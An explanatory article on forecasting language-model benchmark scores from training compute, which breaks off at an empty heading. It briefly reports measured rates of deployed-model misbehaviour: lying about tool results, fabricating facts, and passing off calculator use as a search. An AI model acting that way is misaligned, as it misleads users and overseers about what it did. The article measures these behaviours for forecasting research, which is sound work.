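# Predicting benchmark scores from model scale, and what it shows about predicting deployment behaviour

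## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast judged?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions before releasing it. Training a large model is expensive, and a developer cannot take back what a released model has already told people. Developers and the people who oversee them therefore try to work out beforehand what a model will be like.

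A score forecast estimates how well a larger or later model will do on a particular test. Since about 2020, researchers have documented that models improve as developers use more computation to train them, and that the improvement often follows a simple curve. Score forecasts rely on this pattern. A behaviour forecast estimates how often a released model will do some specific thing in ordinary use, such as inventing a fact or claiming to have finished a job that it never did. Score forecasts have the better reputation. To judge whether they deserve it, we need to know what each kind of forecast refers to and what counts as getting it right.

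### One example of each

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. Delphi is a series of openly released models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of computation. The largest Delphi model solves 25.9% of the GSM8K problems, while those trained with a thousandth of its computation or less solve at most about 2%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points using only those small models.

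The researchers made the forecast by having each small model write its answers jointly with a stronger model that had the worked solution. They varied the amount of help, recorded how accuracy rose with help and with model size, and then calculated the expected accuracy of a large model with no help. The usual method, applied only to the same small models' unaided scores, gave a forecast that was 13 points too low.

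The behaviour example comes from OpenAI, which released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of users' real conversations with the earlier GPT-5.2 and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model then checked those replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One kind is lying about tools, in which the model misstates what a web search or other tool returned, or makes up a result. The researchers forecast 198.2 such replies per 100,000. After release, they counted 206.8 per 100,000 in real use, compared with 65.0 for GPT-5.2.

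That forecast was impressively accurate, but the same exercise badly underestimated what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Both figures are behaviour rates, meaning the share of real conversations or tasks in which a released model does a specified thing.

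### Compute, loss and the two kinds of model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on a pair of numbers. Researchers seldom count the operations directly. They use an approximation, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also rely on for public models:

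C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter takes part in per token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to adjust the model.

Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller Delphi models, lists the largest Delphi model as having 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. Its training compute is therefore C ≈ 6 × (25 × 10⁹) × (600 × 10⁹) = 9 × 10²² FLOP, which Marin rounds to 10²³. Commercial models are a good deal bigger. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Universal scaling law*, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the formula counts only the 80 billion that are active for any one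 token. With 50 trillion training tokens, its compute comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 270 times the unrounded Delphi figure.

Training reduces the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A token the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one it gave a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30. Lower is better, but no model reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

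A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to training compute, model size or data. For loss, a common form is L = c/C^γ + h, where C is training compute and h is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. The researcher estimates c, γ and h from small models. Loss is somewhat abstract, and few people outside a laboratory care about it as much as they care about benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, and accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. The prompt also has to stay fixed, since changing it can change the score. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so van Adrichem and colleagues had each trained copy of a Delphi model attempt every GSM8K problem 64 times without hints and averaged the results.

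Both sorts of forecast also depend on whether the model is a base model or a post-trained one. A base model has completed only the text-prediction stage. A post-trained model has had further training, such as practice on instructions or reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards good answers. Delphi models are base models, while GPT-5.4, like nearly every chatbot the public uses, is post-trained. The formula above covers only the text-prediction stage, so two models with equal C can differ a lot after post-training. Ruan and colleagues analysed base and instruction-tuned models separately for this sort of reason. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) studies what score a developer can expect to reach after post-training, given the compute that went into the base model.

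### Correcting for guessing, and why the curve bends

Raw accuracy can mislead on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore rescale the accuracy Q before fitting anything to it:

Q′ = (Q − chance) / (1 − chance)

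If a model knows the answer to a share Q′ of the items and guesses on the rest, its raw accuracy will be Q′ + (1 − Q′) × chance. Solving for Q′ gives the correction. On a four-option test, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. A score at chance level becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Krajewski and colleagues measured the chance level instead of assuming it, by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. On a test like GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number, guessing almost never succeeds, so the correction hardly changes the score.

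The corrected score has a floor and a ceiling, so a straight line through the points will eventually pass 100%. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve instead. A standard choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to z, a model at 50% climbs to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, with each increase adding less than the last. Van Adrichem and colleagues fix the ends of this curve at 0 and 1 when they plot accuracy against scale, reasoning that a small enough model should get everything wrong and a large enough one everything right. The upper limit is slightly too high for some benchmarks, because they contain items with wrong answer keys. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their own curve with a lower ceiling.

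Test results support the S shape, as does the need to keep accuracy within bounds. On two common multiple-choice tests, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, Krajewski and colleagues found that accuracy rises faster and faster with compute among the smaller models and more and more slowly among the larger ones, a pattern that a simple power law for accuracy cannot produce.

Forecasting is hardest from the bottom of the S. With the same assumption as before, a tenfold increase in compute might take a very weak model from 0.7% to 1.8%, a difference that noise can easily hide. Many different curves pass close to such points but diverge widely further up. Van Adrichem and colleagues show how large the error can be with Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. A logistic curve through the unaided scores of the two smallest models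 gave a forecast near 100% for a model that scored 12%.

### Testing a forecast

The usual check is a back-test, because fitting a curve to known scores doesn't show that it can predict new ones. The forecaster fits the curve to weaker or earlier models, then compares its predictions with the scores of stronger or later models left out of the fit. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curve to 47 models and tested it on 30 others that had used more compute. *Prescriptive Scaling* instead fits on earlier generations and tests on later ones, which also checks whether the relation holds when developers change how they train models.

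The difficulty of a forecasting test depends on which models are held out. If a researcher holds out models at random, most of them fall between models that stayed in the sample, so predicting their scores is interpolation. Forecasting a model bigger than any in the sample is extrapolation, which is harder and is what developers need. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) raises the same concern about test items, for which a random split is fair only under exchangeability, meaning that test cases and later cases could be swapped without changing their statistics.

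Forecasts also vary widely in how far they extrapolate, and a reported error means little without that distance. Krajewski and colleagues report an average error of about 2 percentage points over a gap of up to 6.7 times in compute, while the GSM8K forecast spans a factor of a thousand.

The answers in a back-test already exist, which is a weakness that is hard to remove. A researcher who tries several formulas and keeps the best one has used the answers, even without intending to cheat. Some back-tests are also too easy. On simple arithmetic, Ruan and colleagues found that their usual cut-off left many near-perfect models in the fitting set, so they lowered it to a quarter. The test data may also be only partly held out. Bu and colleagues forecast the loss of MAI-Base-2 across a gap of about 130 times in compute with errors of at most 0.68%, but their fit included the first three of the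 model's 95 recorded checkpoints.

A preregistered forecast is stronger evidence, because the forecaster publishes or registers it before anyone knows the result. Marin did this for the largest Delphi model and predicted its final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the training run. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models.

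OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) simply calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered. In the paper, Williams and colleagues explain that they registered one set before release, then improved their method and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from the improved method, so the forecasts behind them were made without knowledge of the results, but not before release. After looking at the outcomes, the team also corrected mistakes, one of which had made their method look better than it was. They deserve credit for all this, but a reader could not learn it from the word "preregistered" alone.

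Finally, a forecast should beat a naive baseline, meaning a guess that takes no skill. The simplest is to assume no change. For GSM8K, that would mean predicting that the large Delphi model scores 2% or less, like the small ones, which is wrong by at least 24 points. Even the ordinary method's 13-point error is smaller. For lying about tools, it would mean repeating GPT-5.2's rate of 65.0 per 100,000, when the actual rate was more than three times that.

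A forecast of no change can be hard to beat, however. Thomas and colleagues followed 19 models on 12 benchmarks whose items are dated. Predicting that a model would do as well on next year's items as on this year's gave errors about a third smaller than predicting its average over all past years, which is effectively what a normal benchmark score is.

### Percentage points and factors

People who forecast scores give their errors in percentage points. A point is the same number of test items anywhere on the scale, and most interesting scores are well away from zero. An error given as a ratio depends on whether right or wrong answers are counted. If a forecaster predicts 98% and the model gets 96%, the forecast is off by a factor of 1.02 in right answers and 2 in wrong ones.

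Which of two score forecasts looks better can depend on whether the error is measured in points or as a share of the true score. Krajewski and colleagues missed by 3.0 points on HellaSwag and by 1.5 points on LBPP, a programming test, so their LBPP forecast looks better in points. As a share of the true score, the LBPP error was larger, at 13.4% compared with 3.7% for HellaSwag, because the models scored so low on LBPP.

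With behaviour rates this problem takes over completely, since nearly all of them are tiny. Williams and colleagues mostly use a multiplicative factor, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller, so that forecasting double and forecasting half count as equally wrong. OpenAI puts the median error across its forecasts at 1.5 times: for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or of about 6.7. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the researchers add half a case to every count and one to every total. Three of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show what the choice of unit does (rates are per 100,000 replies):

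| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Error as a factor | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 0.009 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 0.195 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 0.034 |

In percentage points all three look superb, and calculator hacking looks better than fabricated facts. Someone deciding whether to release the model would want to know that one of these problems was going to be 21 times as common as expected, and only the factor makes that visible. (On fabricated facts, incidentally, "no change" would have been off by a factor of just 1.2.)

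The errors of the two tasks therefore can't be compared directly. The ordinary GSM8K forecast was 13 points too low, an error of a factor of 2, which is worse than OpenAI's median for behaviour. The calculator-hacking forecast had an error of about 0.03 points, some ninety times smaller than the best GSM8K forecast's error of 3 points. Neither comparison is good evidence of forecasting skill. It is more useful to compare how much each task's forecasts improve on "no change", how far they extrapolate, and whether the forecaster was blind to the result.

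Marin's forecasters predicted a large model's loss to within a fraction of a percent using only much smaller models, and some benchmark forecasts have also held up over long gaps. OpenAI's forecasters had the finished model and could test it on hundreds of thousands of real conversations, yet their forecast for one behaviour was still wrong by a factor of 21. These results leave open what makes a score easier to forecast than a behaviour.

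## How is a benchmark score predicted from training compute?

Forecasting a benchmark score is easiest for a developer predicting the next model in a series, where each model is trained in the same way but with more compute than the last. A two-step forecast predicts a loss from compute, then the score from that loss, while a direct forecast predicts the score straight from compute. Large developers had published an example of each by 2024.

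### GPT-4 and Llama 3

HumanEval is a set of programming problems. The model writes a short Python function and a computer runs it to see whether it works. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's results on these problems, based on models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI registered the forecast before GPT-4 finished training. The formula was

−mean(log pass rate) = α / C^k

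A problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that solve it. The mean is taken over problems, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models.

The forecast covered only part of the benchmark. A problem that a model never solves has a pass rate of zero, which has no finite logarithm, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

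Averaging logarithms also gives a different number from the score people usually quote. If a model solves one problem on 90% of attempts and another on 1%, its ordinary average is 45.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%. OpenAI did not forecast GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score, which was 67.0%.

Meta's forecast covered an even wider gap in compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) forecasts the largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science, using small models trained with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small models. The forecast was slightly too low.

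Meta first fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. To fit the curve, it added models from the older Llama 2 family, which were trained with more compute than the small models and on different data. It therefore extrapolated the loss all the way to the target model from the small models alone, but used stronger models as well to relate loss to accuracy. Meta shows the result for one benchmark, on a chart, so this is a good demonstration of the method but weak evidence about how often it works.

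### Two steps: compute to loss, loss to score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) describe a similar method in much more detail in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text.

Their first step starts from a standard formula for loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula separates N from D because two models trained with the same compute can differ in size and in how much text they see. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Gadre and colleagues measure this practice,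 called over-training, by M = D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter.

If α and β are equal, substituting C = 6ND turns the formula into

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) / C^η, with η = α/2

For any fixed M, the bracket is constant, so the formula becomes an ordinary power law in compute. Changing M moves the curve up or down without changing how steeply the reducible part of the loss falls. Gadre and colleagues found this pattern in their data as parallel lines on a logarithmic plot, for M from 20 to 640.

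The second step relates the loss to the share of questions the model gets wrong, averaged over 17 tasks:

Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error rate drops. To make a forecast, the researcher puts the planned C and M into the first formula, then puts the resulting L into the second.

To make its forecasts, the loss formula needed only five small models of the 104, which took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total to train. The error formula also needed a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the total to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest model being forecast had 6.9 billion parameters, and training it on 138 billion tokens took about 20 times as much compute as that total.

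For the version of this target trained on the RedPajama text collection, the forecast of the average error rate was off by 0.05% of the true value. That accuracy is partly luck, since the same procedure was off by 2.94% on another collection, RefinedWeb, and by 3.6% for a heavily over-trained model. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit also raised the RedPajama forecast's error from 0.05% to 10.64%.

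Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, they missed the error rate by 26% to 82% of its true value, depending on the training text. For a model that gets 30% of questions wrong, an 80% miss would be 24 percentage points. Averaging helps because models do better than forecast on some tasks and worse on others, and these errors offset each other. The choice of tasks also helps. Gadre and colleagues kept the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. A later re-analysis of the full pool found a much less regular pattern.

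In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict scores on individual tasks for two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. The data for the predictions came from a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to train the two targets.

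Gadre and colleagues used the loss on general web text. Bhagia and colleagues instead used a task loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A good reason to use a measure closer to the test is that models with identical pretraining loss have performed quite differently on tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which looks for better intermediate measures, cites earlier work that found this.

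For each task, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the formula in N and D above to the task losses of the 16 finished models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy:

Acc = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

This second fit had about 1,400 points, because it also used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The results, in percent correct, were:

| Task | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
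|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Even the poor ARC-Challenge forecast was much more accurate than assuming the target would score the same as the largest ladder model, which scored only about 40%. But the researchers had already dropped two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, on which the ladder models did not improve steadily.

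The excellent result on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, also deserves less weight because Bhagia and colleagues chose their method knowing the target models' scores. They also tried general web-text loss, whose average relative error over the eight tasks was 3.0% for the 7B model and 5.4% for the 13B model, compared with 5.9% and 6.1% for task loss. They kept task loss, reasonably, because it worked best on MMLU, the test they cared about most.

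### One step: compute to score

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, leave out the loss. Their formula is

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy after the correction for guessing, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q approaches 1. The formula closely resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval, but takes the logarithm of the average score where OpenAI averaged the logarithms for single problems. A few problems that no small model can solve therefore do no harm.

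Suppose, with invented numbers, that corrected accuracy Q on a four-choice test is 0.30 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.50 at 10²¹. Using natural logarithms, −log Q is 1.204 for the smaller model and 0.693 for the larger. Ten times the compute divides −log Q by 1.737, so α is log₁₀(1.737), or about 0.24. At 10²² FLOP, the predicted value of −log Q is 0.693 / 1.737 = 0.399, which gives Q = e^(−0.399) ≈ 0.67. Adding back the correct guesses gives a raw accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.75.

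Two models are too few for a real forecast. If the larger one had scored 0.52 by luck, the forecast would have been 0.70, so a two-point error in that model's score would cause a three-point error in the forecast.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they fitted the formula to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out any that scored less than 5 points above chance. They then predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, 0.7 on ARC-Challenge and 1.7 on HumanEval. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

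They also tried a more flexible formula, with extra constants that let the curve bend at a fitted point. Its average error was 2.5 points, but it beat the simple formula on six of the twelve benchmarks. So these results are better evidence that scores follow some smooth curve than that they follow the simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network, trained on the histories of public models to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves.

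The basic direct formula assumes a constant number of training tokens per parameter. To cover over-trained models, Krajewski and colleagues replace the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β, which is the loss formula without its irreducible part. The average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included the most heavily over-trained ones.

Scores near chance are a bigger problem, and more compute may not cure it quickly. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the ordinary curve to Delphi models of up to 10²² FLOP, only a factor of ten short of the target, it was still 12 points too low on GSM8K. Their method of giving the small models help adds a term to z in the logistic curve. In its simplest form,

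z = β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

where H is the amount of help, which is zero in the unaided forecast. Across GSM8K and two harder tests, this cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. It does require a worked solution to each problem, or a stronger model to provide the help.

### Do two steps compound errors?

Krajewski and colleagues also ran two-step forecasts on their own models. In that comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average. The two-step forecasts were off by 4.4 points when they used a straight line to convert loss to accuracy, and by 4.7 points when they used an S-shaped curve.

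Their explanation is that any error in the predicted loss carries into the second formula, which adds its own error. An error in the loss changes the predicted accuracy more where the second curve is steeper. If accuracy rises by 5 points for every 0.1 that the loss falls, a loss forecast that is 0.1 too high makes the predicted accuracy 5 points too low, even if the second formula is perfect.

In the model ladder, the errors from the two steps compounded for the 7B model on ARC-Challenge. The predicted task loss was 7.0% too high, and the second formula put accuracy 7.6% too low even when given the true loss. Chained together, the two steps gave an accuracy forecast 16.9% too low. Errors can also partly cancel, as on Social IQa, where the steps were off by 4.3% and 4.7% but the final forecast was off by only 2.0%.

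Compounding may not explain the whole gap. Krajewski and colleagues write that two-step formulas often fit the small models better but forecast worse, which would suggest a problem with extrapolation. In their own averages, however, the direct formula also fits better, accounting for 98.6% of the variation in the fitted scores, compared with 94.3% and 97.4% for the two-step versions. Some of the difference may come from a poor choice of second formula.

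Bhagia and colleagues got a less favourable result when they merged their two formulas into one. The merged formula was worse on four of the eight tasks, and the fit failed on CommonsenseQA. However, they had to estimate its seven constants from 16 finished models, while the Apple formula has two constants and was fitted to many more runs. These results support using a simple direct formula when a developer can train dozens of small models that score clearly above chance.

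The two-step method is still useful for developers who can't. Its second step can use checkpoints, or older models as Meta's did. Loss often keeps improving while accuracy is stuck near chance, so very small models can contribute to the first step, although the second still needs some models that have begun to succeed. The two-step method also lets the forecaster see which step went wrong. Bhagia and colleagues found that tasks whose loss jumped around between neighbouring checkpoints of the largest ladder model tended to have large errors in the second step. Forecasters can check for this in advance.

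The main practical difficulty is finding a suitable loss. Researchers can measure the probability of the one correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but a programming problem has many correct programs. This doesn't necessarily rule out the method, since Marin uses two-step forecasts for HumanEval and GSM8K as well as MMLU.

### Forecasts from reinforcement-learning compute

All these forecasts concern the text-prediction stage of training. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, and a forecast for a finished chatbot would have to cover both.

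Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how scores rise during this training. They fit the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C is reinforcement-learning compute, and C_mid is the compute at which R has risen halfway from R₀ to A. B sets how steeply R rises with compute. With B = 2, R has risen 80% of the way to A at twice C_mid.

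The largest experiment in "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to results up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores from there to 100,000. A larger model also followed its forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs at a smaller scale suggested a margin of error of about 2 points either way on the ceiling, the score at which the curve levels off.

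This is an easier task than the forecasts above. The fitted points come from earlier in the same run, so the forecast covers further training of one model, over a factor of two or three in compute. The test problems are also very similar to the training problems, because Khatri and colleagues wanted to compare training methods and so measured success on 1,000 problems held back at random from the training set. Scores on AIME, an outside competition, rose along with the held-back score, but the researchers did not forecast them. In some runs with small batches (few problems per training update), scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the held-back score kept climbing.

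In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) forecast scores on outside benchmarks. They trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests and for the average over all tests, but much less so for coding and planning.

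The researchers compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the simple curve, while the mixed run levelled off and the simple curve increasingly overestimated its score. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from a good fit early in training which curve to trust later, even for two copies of the same model.

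Transfer to other subjects also depended on the starting model. The same mathematics training moved the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. A developer can't assume that a curve measured on one base model will apply to another.

### What the forecasters hold fixed

A forecast of this kind applies only if the developer does the same thing with more compute, using the same or nearly the same training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on general web text alone, without the code and mathematics in their usual mixture, their formula still fitted the scores on eight general tests. But the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, so curves fitted to the usual mixture would not have predicted those scores.

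The training recipe matters just as much. When Meta tried adding GSM8K's training problems to the last phase of Llama 3's training, the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose by 24%, but the 405-billion-parameter model's score barely changed. A curve fitted to small models trained with that extra phase would have predicted the large model's score poorly. To avoid such a mismatch, Bhagia and colleagues trained one of their target models on another 50 billion tokens. Its training had stopped early, before its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) had fallen as planned, and the extra training completed the schedule.

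Finally, the test and the scoring method have to stay the same. The ladder forecasts score each possible answer separately and count the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Models with fewer than several billion parameters can't do this reliably, so every model in the ladder would have scored close to chance on the same questions. Scoring also matters outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which forecasts the performance of game-playing programs across a hundredfold range of compute, finds Elo ratings much easier to predict than average game scores.

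A developer can keep all of this the same across its own models, but someone working with other companies' released models can control only the test and the scoring.

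## How can one law cover models from different developers?

An observational scaling law is a scaling law fitted to existing models from many developers, instead of to models trained for the purpose. Few researchers can afford to train a series of models at increasing scales, but the scores of hundreds of released models are public. Using these scores costs very little, and they cover far more models than any one developer has. However, training compute, the measure of scale behind most of the forecasts so far, is a poor way to compare models from different developers.

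### Equal compute, unequal models

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families, and estimated training compute wherever the developer had published enough to do so. A family is a series of models that one developer trains in much the same way at several sizes. These four models from their list used similar amounts of compute:

| Model | Training compute (10²¹ FLOP) | MMLU (%) | HumanEval (%) |
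|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 30.9 | 12.2 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 336 | 69.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 548 | 63.9 | 23.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 514 | 55.0 | 47.6 |

BLOOM, an early multilingual model, used slightly more compute than Alibaba's Qwen1.5 but scored less than half as much on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. Its developers trained it on about two tokens per parameter, compared with almost 290 for the Qwen model. The two models also differ in their training text and in many other ways, so the table can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap in scores.

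Multiplying each family's compute by a single efficiency rating would not fix this, because which family does better can depend on the test. LLaMA and CodeLlama, both from Meta, used nearly equal compute, but LLaMA does much better on exam questions and CodeLlama does much better on programming.

Fitting a separate curve to each family avoids the problem but leaves too few data points, because most families have only three to five models. Ruan and colleagues found that forecasting accurately from compute within one family usually required at least five models. Even then, for each of the two families they tried, the forecast was good on one task and bad on another.

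### Capabilities in place of compute

Their solution is to compare models by what they can already do. They assume that a model's benchmark scores all reflect a few underlying capabilities:

B_i ≈ γ_i · S

B_i is the model's score on benchmark i, and S is a short list of numbers, one for each capability. The weights γ_i show how much each capability counts for that benchmark. The dot means multiplying each number in S by its weight and adding the results.

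Nobody can observe S directly, so Ruan and colleagues estimate it by principal component analysis. Suppose there were only two benchmarks, and we plotted each model as a point with one score on each axis. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted combination of its two scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining variation. If the cloud is thin enough, a model's position along the first component describes the model almost as well as both scores do.

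The real table has eight benchmarks, so the cloud has eight dimensions, but it is still long and thin. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance (the total spread of the scores around their averages), and the first three together account for about 97%. The first component is roughly a weighted average of all eight tests. The second mostly separates models that are good at mathematics and code from the others, and the third mainly reflects programming.

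The next assumption connects these capabilities to compute within each family f:

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

Here ν_f is the family's starting point and θ_f is how fast its capabilities rise as compute grows, and both can differ between families. This straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component within each family, but it fit the other two components less closely.

Finally, the score Y on some new target test is an S-shaped function of the capabilities:

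Y ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β · S + α

This formula doesn't depend on the family, so two models with the same capabilities should get the same target score no matter who trained them or how much compute it took. This lets 21 families share one curve. If we substitute the straight line for S, we get an ordinary S-shaped forecast from compute, with a separate slope and starting point for each family.

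### Equivalent FLOPs

An abstract capability score is hard to picture, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into the amount of compute a model from a reference family, Meta's Llama 2, would need to do equally well on the target test.

Take GSM8K, with each model writing out its reasoning before it answers. The fitted formula is

z = 2.04 × log₁₀(C̄) − 5.53

where C̄ is the Llama-2-equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The published version also gives z as a weighted sum of a model's scores on other benchmarks. For Qwen1.5 14B this sum comes to 0.57, which means a forecast of 64% on GSM8K. Solving for C̄ gives log₁₀(C̄) = (0.57 + 5.53) / 2.04 = 2.99, or about 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The model is therefore worth a Llama 2 model with nearly three times its compute.

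For BLOOM, z is −2.32 and the forecast is 9%. Its equivalent compute is 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of what its developers used. The two models used similar amounts of real compute, but their equivalent compute differs by a factor of 26. As a check, the smallest Llama 2 model has an equivalent compute of 8.0 × 10²² FLOP, close to its actual 8.4 × 10²².

The conversion applies to one target at a time. CodeLlama converts to more Llama 2 compute for a test that depends on programming than for one that depends on general knowledge. The individual weights in the formula are also hard to interpret, because when test scores rise and fall together, a regression can give one test too much weight and subtract some of it through another. The negative weight on XWinograd, a multilingual test, therefore doesn't show that learning languages makes a model worse at arithmetic.

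### How good were the forecasts?

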